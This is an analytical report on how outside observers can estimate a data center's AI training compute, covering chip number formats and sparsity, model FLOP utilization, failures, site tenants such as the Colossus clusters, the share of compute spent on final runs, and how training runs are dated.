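OpenAI's spending provides a more independent test of the conversion from power to speed. The company disclosed about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI calculated 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills and rental prices gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000, and differed by a factor of 1.3.

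### Number formats and data sheets

Even an analyst who knows the exact number of chips can get their speed wrong. Chips work faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without its number format.

Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros that occur in a regular pattern. Many of the speeds on Nvidia's data sheets assume it. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so the right figure for them is the "dense" speed, which counts every operation. The table gives peak speeds per chip in units of 10¹² FLOP/s, based on specifications from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

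| Format | H100, dense | H100, with sparsity | GB200, dense | GB200, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | not supported | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second both for dense 8-bit calculations and for 16-bit calculations with sparsity. Using a sparse figure for a dense calculation doubles the estimate. So does using the 8-bit speed for a model trained in 16-bit, or a GB200's 4-bit speed for a model trained in 8-bit.

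The choice of format can also change comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026 if no AI chips were exported or smuggled to China. The American gain was 21 times China's using the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's newest chips, and 49 times using their 4-bit speed.

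Halving a chip's listed speed with sparsity doesn't always give its speed without sparsity. For a rack of GB300 chips, Nvidia lists a 4-bit speed of 1,440 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with sparsity and 1,080 × 10¹⁵ without. Halving the first number gives 720 × 10¹⁵, which is too low by a factor of 1.5. The same rack is 30 times slower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the kind used in training. The two speeds are equal on the H100 and GB200, so someone used to those chips could easily use the integer speed by mistake.

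The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to a module that Nvidia calls a superchip, which combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor. A GB200 NVL72 rack therefore holds 36 superchips but 72 AI chips. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 individual AI chips. Misreading the term doubles or halves the estimate.

Reported power can resolve the ambiguity. If the 110,000 "GB200 processors" at Colossus 2 were superchips, their servers would need about 403 MW, but SpaceX reported only 210 MW, which suggests they were not superchips. Nvidia has at times counted in another way. Its chief executive originally gave the figure of 3 million chips as "6 million GPUs", because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately.

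These mistakes can multiply. An analyst who mistook the 110,000 processors for superchips and used the highest speed on the data sheet, 4-bit with sparsity, would calculate 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is eight times the correct 8-bit figure, a larger error than uncertainty about the site's power or chips could cause. Unlike that uncertainty, these mistakes can be avoided by reading the footnotes.

### What peak speed leaves out

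Peak FLOP/s does not reflect how quickly a chip can fetch numbers from memory or exchange them with other chips. The H100 and its successor, the H200, use the same processor silicon, according to the Institute for Progress, and Epoch AI groups them together in its sales estimates. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 as having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reading it 1.4 times as fast. The H200 can therefore do some work faster than the H100, even though their peak speeds are the same.

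Networking differs even more between generations. The fastest connections link H100s in groups of eight, but link all 72 chips in a GB200 rack, at twice the speed per chip. SemiAnalysis credits this design for the GB200's lead in running large models split across dozens of chips. Each GB300 chip has twice the GB200's connection speed to the outside network and about 1.5 times its memory, yet counts as the same number of H100-equivalents.

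Nvidia projected that a cluster of about 32,800 GB200 chips would train one very large model four times as fast as the same number of H100s. The difference in peak 8-bit speed explains a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 1.6 for memory, networking and everything else. Nvidia has an incentive to choose a flattering example, so 1.6 is probably near the high end. A training-compute estimate has to include any such advantage in its utilization figure.

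### The speed of the 239 MW site

If the hypothetical site holds GB200 chips, it matches the first Colossus 2 cluster, at about 278,000 H100-equivalents or 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An observer who knows the owner and the opening date can usually guess the chip generation well. For that observer, a reasonable illustrative 90% range is a factor of 1.5 either way, or 185,000 to 417,000 H100-equivalents (3.7 × 10²⁰ to 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s). This range covers errors in the overheads and some chips of another generation, but not a site full of H100s, which would have only about 164,000. It also treats the 239 MW as exact, so error in the power estimate would widen it.

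An observer who doesn't know the chip type has to consider chips ranging from Huawei's Ascend, which would provide about 114,000 H100-equivalents for this much power, to the TPUs that Epoch AI assumes are in Google's newest Omaha building, which would provide about 336,000. A sensible central estimate would then be about 200,000, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 400,000, roughly a factor of 2 in each direction.

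## How much of the peak speed training achieves

The hypothetical 239 MW site has a peak speed of about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if it holds GB200 chips. How close a training run comes to that speed depends on the model's design, the quality of the software and how often the hardware fails, none of which an outside observer can see.

### Calculating utilization

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on one token takes about six operations for each parameter, the adjustable internal numbers that make up the model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, two of the six are a multiplication and an addition that the model needs to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. This gives the usual formula for MFU:

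utilization = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Older models used all their parameters for every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks ("experts"). DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so an analyst who put the total into the formula would overstate its utilization 18-fold.

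DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives enough detail to work through the formula. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections. They processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁶ = 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s achieved

2,048 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 2.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak

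7.0 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2.03 × 10¹⁸ = 35%

DeepSeek itself reports a utilization of 38.9% or 43.7%. Both figures include attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, which the simple formula leaves out. The lower figure counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, while the higher one counts comparisons in both directions. Utilization for the same run at the same speed can therefore be 35, 39 or 44%, depending on how much of the attention is counted. The gap is smaller for some models, such as Beam, where attention made up only about 2% of the operations, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

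### Busy chips and lost time

Data center software often reports a "GPU utilization" that is much higher than MFU. *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, points out that this measure counts a chip as busy even while it is moving data or waiting for another chip. A chip can therefore show high utilization while doing little of the arithmetic that training needs.

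Developers also lose time when a run stops or has to repeat work. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) treats this as a separate factor, goodput, the share of time in which the run makes progress:

hardware compute used = model FLOP ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Goodput can matter as much as MFU. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but took about 57 because of failures. An observer who knew the run's dates and MFU, but not its goodput, would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 2.3.

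Published MFU figures differ in how much of this lost time they include. Beam's developers reached 21% during steady training but averaged 18% over all training steps, because the first steps after each restart were slow.

### Where the speed goes

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if developers don't optimize it. The problem is worst on H100s, because their fast connections only link chips within a group of eight, and much of the traffic has to go between groups. A GB200 rack's fast connections can carry all of the traffic, and Nvidia found that the main delay there came from the CPUs, which could not hand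 out work to the chips fast enough.

Memory is another limit. The chips need to store all 685 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, even though each token uses only 37 billion, and they also need room for intermediate results. When the intermediate results don't fit, the software can discard some and recalculate them later. MFU excludes this extra arithmetic because the model doesn't strictly require it.

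AI chips also run small experts less efficiently, because the chips are fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers. In Nvidia's measurements, such multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the largest Llama 3 model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the chips that hold them take longer to finish and leave the other chips idle.

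Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips, which then work like stations on an assembly line. At the beginning and end of each training step, some groups are idle. This idle time took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step in DeepSeek-V3's training, or about 10%.

Breakdowns also slow training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips in which the failure of any one chip forced the whole job to restart from its last saved state. The developers kept four spare servers ready and had hardware trouble almost every week. Meta's Llama 3 run used about 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 110,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about every half hour. But failure rates vary a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips, about five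 times Llama 3's failure rate per chip.

### Measured values

The table shows what share of peak speed several models achieved. It includes Llama 3 and PaLM, a 2022 Google model, for historical context. The Llama 3 figure comes from *the yield rate of large training clusters*, a blog post by the company Ceramic. The rows marked "test" are Nvidia's benchmark results, converted into percentages of each chip's peak speed without sparsity.

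| Model | Chips | Format used | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 39% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 42% | 21% |
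| DeepSeek-V3, test | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, test | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 32% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B, test | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 37% | 18% |

Nvidia's tests probably overstate the share of peak speed that real training achieves. Nvidia forced an even load on the experts, which real training doesn't have, and used only 256 chips in most tests. Larger clusters usually have lower utilization because more chips have to communicate. Beam achieved 21% of 16-bit peak speed on Nvidia's B300 chips, about half the share that most of the models in the table achieved.

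In the 8-bit tests of DeepSeek-V3, each GB200 was 2.85 times as fast as an H100, compared with the fourfold speedup Nvidia projected. The share of peak speed that the GB200 achieved was 1.13 times the H100's, rather than the 1.6 times implied by Nvidia's projection, so utilization figures from the older chips are a reasonable guide to the newer ones.

### Why 8-bit training has a lower percentage

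Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak speed but doesn't double training speed. When Nvidia made the change for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, each chip's achieved speed rose 22%, from 857 to 1,048 trillion operations a second. Utilization therefore fell from 34% of the 16-bit peak to 21% of the 8-bit peak.

Training in 8-bit achieves a smaller share of peak speed because 8-bit arithmetic mainly speeds up the large multiplications. If these take half the training time and become twice as fast, the total time would fall by a quarter. Training would then be a third faster, before subtracting the time spent converting numbers between formats. Ceramic's rule of thumb is that the share falls from a typical 40% of peak to about 20% for mixture-of-experts models trained in 8-bit.

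Developers don't always make clear which peak they use. DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit but reports its utilization against the 16-bit peak, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, also uses the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50% fits the 16-bit column of the table much better than the 8-bit one. H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, so an analyst who multiplied them by 40% would probably overestimate training compute by a factor of about two.

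### Reinforcement learning

All the figures so far are for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It has much lower utilization because the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters from memory to do only a little arithmetic. In pre-training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the parameters. Generating many attempts at once narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. DeepSeek describes generation speed as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Beam's developers point out that the chips that update the model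 can also sit idle while they wait for finished attempts.

Few developers publish utilization figures for reinforcement learning, so analysts have to assume a range. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed one to estimate what two Chinese companies had spent on training. Their main text gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20, but their appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the 10th and 90th percentiles. They don't explain the difference. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 0.10 and about 0.03, so the choice of range changes the estimated compute for a given number of chip-hours by a factor of about three.

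For pre-training, the main text and the appendix both give a range of 0.15 to 0.35. Denain and Wu set it lower than Epoch AI's usual range because they assumed the companies used H800s, which have slower connections. DeepSeek's run on H800s achieved 0.35 by the simple formula, the top of the range. The range may be a little low, or DeepSeek's engineers may be unusually good at getting speed out of these chips.

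### The xAI memo

In spring 2026, journalists obtained an internal memo in which xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" (Business Insider, *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*). He planned to improve it significantly within two months. The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks and that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips in total. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%.

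A single training run's utilization can be far from the company-wide average. The Information describes training as "bursty", with periods of heavy use followed by quieter ones in which researchers study the results. Denain and Wu note that experiments have lower utilization than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If 100,000 of the 500,000 chips were training a new model at 35% utilization while the other 400,000 averaged 5%, the company-wide average would still be 11%.

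The average sets an upper limit on a single run's utilization, because one run can't do more arithmetic than all the company's chips together. If the chips were equally fast and a run used half of them throughout the period, its utilization could have been at most 22%. The limit also depends on whether xAI calculated the average from the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak speed, which would change the percentage by a factor of two.

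Comparisons with other companies need the same caution. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares xAI's figure with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Google's 46% matches PaLM's 2022 result, so it may describe one well-tuned run rather than the company's overall figure.

Some of xAI's difficulties seem to have come from the hardware. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays between sites, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations made Colossus 1 hard to use for xAI's own models. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a blogger's summary of The Information's reporting, says some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look higher. The evidence for this is thin, but if it is true, some of the 11% went into work that improved no model.

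### What power draw reveals

An observer can't reliably infer a site's utilization from its electricity use, because a chip can draw nearly full power while doing little useful arithmetic. Moving data to and from memory takes energy, and so does recalculating discarded results, which MFU doesn't count. Huxiu notes that even idle chips use a lot of electricity. According to *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (2024), training needs peak power from processors, memory and storage for days or months. Two sites could therefore draw the same power while one trained at 15% of peak speed and the other at 35%.

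Low power draw is more informative, since chips can't do much arithmetic without electricity. If a site used a third of its power capacity for a month, we could safely conclude that no large run had kept all its chips busy.

Sudden changes in power use could also help an observer distinguish training from serving customers. Meta found that when all its chips paused together, for instance to save their progress, power use could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. An observer with second-by-second grid data might recognize such swings as a sign that thousands of chips were working on one job, but the swings would not show how efficiently the training ran.

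### The range for the hypothetical site

A reasonable range for pre-training at the hypothetical site is 15 to 35% of 8-bit peak speed, as the 10th and 90th percentiles. These are Denain and Wu's numbers, although they mostly applied them to 16-bit peaks. The shares of 8-bit peak in the table are all between 16 and 25%, so the range may be somewhat optimistic. I keep the upper end because the leading developers publish little about their efficiency and have billions of dollars of chips to make better use of. The share could also fall below the lower end, since Beam's average of 18% of 16-bit peak would be about 9% of 8-bit peak.

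The range is meant to include time lost to failures, because an observer can at best find out when a run started and ended. It doesn't cover long periods of reinforcement learning, when utilization would be lower.

Training achieves about 0.23 of peak speed, taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. There is an 80% chance that the true fraction is within a factor of 1.5 of this, and a 90% chance that it is within a factor of 1.7. The standard deviation is 0.14 in base-10 logarithms, slightly more than the 0.11 for IT power. If the site holds GB200s, its useful speed would be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with an 80% range of 8 × 10¹⁹ to 1.9 × 10²⁰. At 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a run using every chip would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

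## Who uses the site and for what work

The figure of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the hypothetical site assumes that one training run uses every chip. But several developers may share a site, and each may use its chips for something other than training. Photographs don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI warns that even after a perfect analysis of a building, its analysts sometimes don't know which companies use it or how much of it each one uses, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret.

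### The tenants of Colossus

xAI built Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that it was the only user until May 2026. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would rent the whole site, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. When Epoch AI checked a satellite image from 15 June, the only change it noted since February was some new solar panels. An observer who relied on images would have gone on crediting the site to xAI.

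According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under the deal through May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The deal also gives Anthropic some capacity at Colossus 2, where xAI was then training its next model, Grok 5. By August, Epoch AI listed xAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a coding-tool maker that SpaceX has bought, as users of Colossus 2, but did not report how much of the capacity each used.

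Contract prices allow a rough guess at how much computing capacity Anthropic rents. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000. That would cover all of Colossus 1 plus about 100,000 at Colossus 2, or roughly a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity in mid-June. The two contracts differ in length and timing, so Anthropic's true share of Colossus 2 could easily be half or twice that.

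SpaceX has probably rented out more computing power since its May agreement with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX between May and October add up to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with only about $45 billion of that from the May agreement. Over the summer, SpaceX also discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies.

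A change of tenant can make a capability estimate meaningless even if every physical measurement was right. Colossus 1 has almost the same peak speed as the hypothetical site, so a run using all its chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. In April 2026, that was a fair upper limit on the daily compute xAI could put into training a Grok model there. By June, with Anthropic as the tenant, it had no bearing on Grok, and it may have had little bearing on Claude either. *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the new capacity would serve its paying subscribers, which is inference and adds nothing to any model's training compute.

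The lease could still help Anthropic train a larger model somewhere else. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. If Anthropic moves its subscribers' requests to Colossus 1 in Memphis, it can train on the chips that previously handled them. Colossus 1 equals about 23% of all the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so the effect could be large. If Anthropic trained a model at Colossus 1, the observer would also have to use Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency in the estimate instead of xAI's, and the same FLOP would imply a different capability.

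Even good databases can mislead about who used a site at a given time. Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in rows dated September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before the lease. The column evidently gives the current user, so anyone who used it to work out who trained models there in 2025 would credit the wrong company.

### How much each developer uses in total

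Since few site-level arrangements are public, analysts often start from the other end and estimate how much computing capacity a developer has at all its sites together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
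| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The two Colossus sites |

These are capacities available to each developer, and some of the chips may be idle at any given time.

The estimate of Anthropic's capacity depends on a figure from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several ways to reconcile the two figures, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. It also widened the range of its estimate because OpenAI may be biased.

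It is also unclear what should count as a developer's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Epoch AI counts the chips used for this as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. Microsoft has similarly sold access to OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Epoch AI thinks the choice to include or exclude such chips could change the estimates by 10 to 25%. For anyone interested in training, excluding them makes more sense, since the developer may be unable to move them to research.

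Google's and Meta's computing for frontier AI is hard to separate from their other AI computing. Both companies use large numbers of AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google has said that about half its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, but that half includes serving DeepMind's Gemini models to companies. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's total at 32% to 67%. It estimates Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's chips at 33% to 80%, a range it calls "pretty rough".

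### Compute at sites nobody has counted

A developer's computing capacity is usually spread over many sites. xAI was an exception, with about nine tenths of its capacity at the two Colossus sites at the end of 2025. Anthropic's largest site, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or two fifths of Anthropic's estimated total. OpenAI's capacity was more dispersed. Its best-known site, Abilene, had two buildings running by then, with about 206 MW of IT power between them. An observer who watched only Abilene would have seen about 11% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW.

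Nobody has a complete list of AI data centers. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites, which Epoch AI estimated had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. It calculates coverage by comparing the sites it knows about with its estimates of how many chips have been sold, so errors in either affect the result.

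Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, with a lower size limit outside the United States. Other sites are missing because they are obscure, including many data centers of less than 100 MW that may never appear in the news.

An estimate of a building's power is about as likely to be too high as too low, so some of the errors cancel when an analyst adds up many buildings, but missing sites can only make the total too low. If the database holds 46% of the world's capacity, the true total is about 2.2 times the visible one. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, the multiplier is 1.3 or 3.3. Better measurements of the known sites don't reduce this multiplier.

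Applying the factor of 2.2 to a single developer would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the capacity missing from the database could therefore belong to companies that train no frontier models. Some could also be at sites that a frontier developer rents without announcing it. An observer who credits a shared site to one developer can overestimate that developer's capacity, even when half the sites are missing.

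The missing sites matter for a single training run if the developer trains the model somewhere else or uses several sites at once. In the year it opened Colossus 1, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle.

### How little goes into final training runs

Even if an observer knows the tenant, most of the tenant's chips are usually used for work other than training the next model it will release. In a study of companies' spending on computing, Denain and Wu estimated how much of each developer's R&D compute went into final training runs. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to make models, including experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and models it never releases.

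| Company | R and D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their computing costs. The OpenAI figure is less reliable because it comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not a filing.

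The companies didn't disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from estimates of each model's training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, at 23% utilization of their 16-bit peak speed and $2.12 an hour, would take about 1.2 million chip-hours and cost $2.6 million. The true utilization and price were unknown, so the estimate used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, including prices mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Each repetition applied the same price and utilization to every model, on the assumption that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. This is cautious, because errors that all the models share don't cancel when the costs are added.

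MiniMax's result depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, close to the other two. That understates the true share, because MiniMax's total still includes spending on Hailuo research. The Z.ai figure may be too high, since the company's disclosure covers rented computing but not hardware it owns.

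Denain and Wu stress that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If final runs take 10% of chip-hours and the remaining work is half as efficient, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. This matters less than it might seem to someone observing a building, because the missing term in the training-compute formula is a share of chips and time, which spending tracks better than FLOP does.

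A bigger limitation is that there are only three companies, and two of them are small. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

### Serving users and doing research

Developers use only some of their chips' computing for R&D. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, about three quarters of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute that year, they used about 5% of the company's total.

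Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. There is no comparable breakdown for 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a financial research firm, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but doesn't separate the cost of serving customers from other spending. The total was about four times as high as in the same months of 2025, while revenue was 13 times as high. Serving customers has therefore probably taken a growing share of the computing budget, though Anthropic may also have become more efficient at it.

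Estimates of how Google divides its computing capacity are somewhat hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of it. Epoch AI points out that if half goes to the cloud business, only about 10% remains for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else.

The share at a single site can differ greatly from these averages, because a developer can concentrate a final run in one place and a few months. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 5% of a year's chip time, or 600,000 chip-months, on a single final run. If the run lasts three months, it needs 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is 72% of the hypothetical site. The same company could have a dozen other sites where the share is zero.

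### Outside signs of the workload

A site's network design is one possible clue to whether the site is used for training or for serving users. Training needs fast connections between all the chips in a run, while a company can serve users from many smaller groups of chips. But photographs can't show the network, and Epoch AI notes that the neighboring buildings it counts as one data center may not be connected to each other.

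Even when a site's network is known, it is a poor guide to how the site will be used later. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest operating cluster that could work as a single unit, setting aside Google's training across several sites. An observer would have classed it as a training site, but nine months later it was supposed to be serving Claude subscribers. Tom's Hardware attributes the change to the mixture of chips that had made the site hard to use for Grok. Good connections help set an upper limit because they show that a site could host a large training run, but they don't show that it is hosting one.

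Company statements are more direct, and companies face legal penalties for false statements in stock-market filings. SpaceX's statement that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 is good evidence that a run was in progress there in May 2026, but it doesn't include how many of the site's chips the run used. Anthropic's announcement about its subscribers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic described what the new capacity was for but didn't promise to keep training off the site.

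Sudden power swings are another possible sign of a large training job, but they may be hard to detect at some sites. Colossus 2 has large batteries that may smooth out the swings, and much of its power has come from the company's own turbines, so the local utility's records would cover only part of its use. Even a clear pattern would not distinguish a final training run from a big experiment, or from training a model the developer never releases.

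### A range for one run's share

When developers disclose how many chips they used, the share of the site varies widely. In February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the 200,000 chips then at Colossus 1, or at least 75%. In late 2024, Meta announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but it used 32,000 chips to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025. If Meta trained it on that cluster, the run used 32% of the chips. The same 32,000 chips would take up 12% of the hypothetical site and 3% of Colossus 2 in June 2026.

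If an observer has reason to think that a final run took place at a site but knows little about the tenant, a reasonable illustrative 90% range for the run's share is 5 to 90%. The lower end is about the share of OpenAI's whole fleet that final runs used, and it also fits a modest run at a very large or shared site. The upper end fits a developer that gives one run almost everything it has at the site. It is somewhat higher than xAI's figure because xAI said "more than" 75%, and lower than 100% because some chips are always broken or held as spares.

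The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 21%, and each end is a factor of 4.2 away. The standard deviation is 0.38, nearly three times that of utilization and more than three times that of IT power. The bell curve fits poorly here because it puts about 4% of cases above 100%, which is impossible. Any calculation that uses it should cut it off at 100%.

The hypothetical site would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day at one end of the range and in about 18 days at the other. The range also leaves out the possibility that the site trains no final model, which may have been the most likely case at Colossus 1 since June 2026.

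## When a training run begins and ends, and what counts as part of it

Duration is the last quantity in the training-compute formula. Developers rarely announce the day a run starts, so outsiders usually infer its dates from events before and after it.

### Dating a run from outside

A run can't start before its chips work, so the date a cluster comes online sets the earliest possible start. Owners' announcements can put that date too early. On 22 July 2024, Elon Musk posted that xAI's Memphis cluster, now called Colossus 1, had gone live, with a network for up to 100,000 H100s. Data Center Dynamics cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI had about 32,000 chips at the time, and noted that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid. At 1,453 watts per chip, 8 MW would run about 5,500 H100s, so the rest of the chips would have needed gas generators. Training had probably not begun yet, because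 engineers need time to debug a new cluster.

Executives sometimes announce the end of a training run. If they don't, the latest events the model can answer questions about give the earliest date on which training could have ended, because some of the training must have happened after those events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) dates models this way, including some whose developers haven't declared a cutoff.

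The method is only precise to within months. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ask models 200 financial questions about each month and look for the month in which accuracy settles at a lower level. They label a result "tight" if the central 90% of repeated estimates span no more than six months, but many training runs are shorter than that. Developers' stated cutoffs can also be ambiguous. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and colleagues list February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the limit of the training data. Neither date shows when the run began, because a developer can add recent text near the end of the run.

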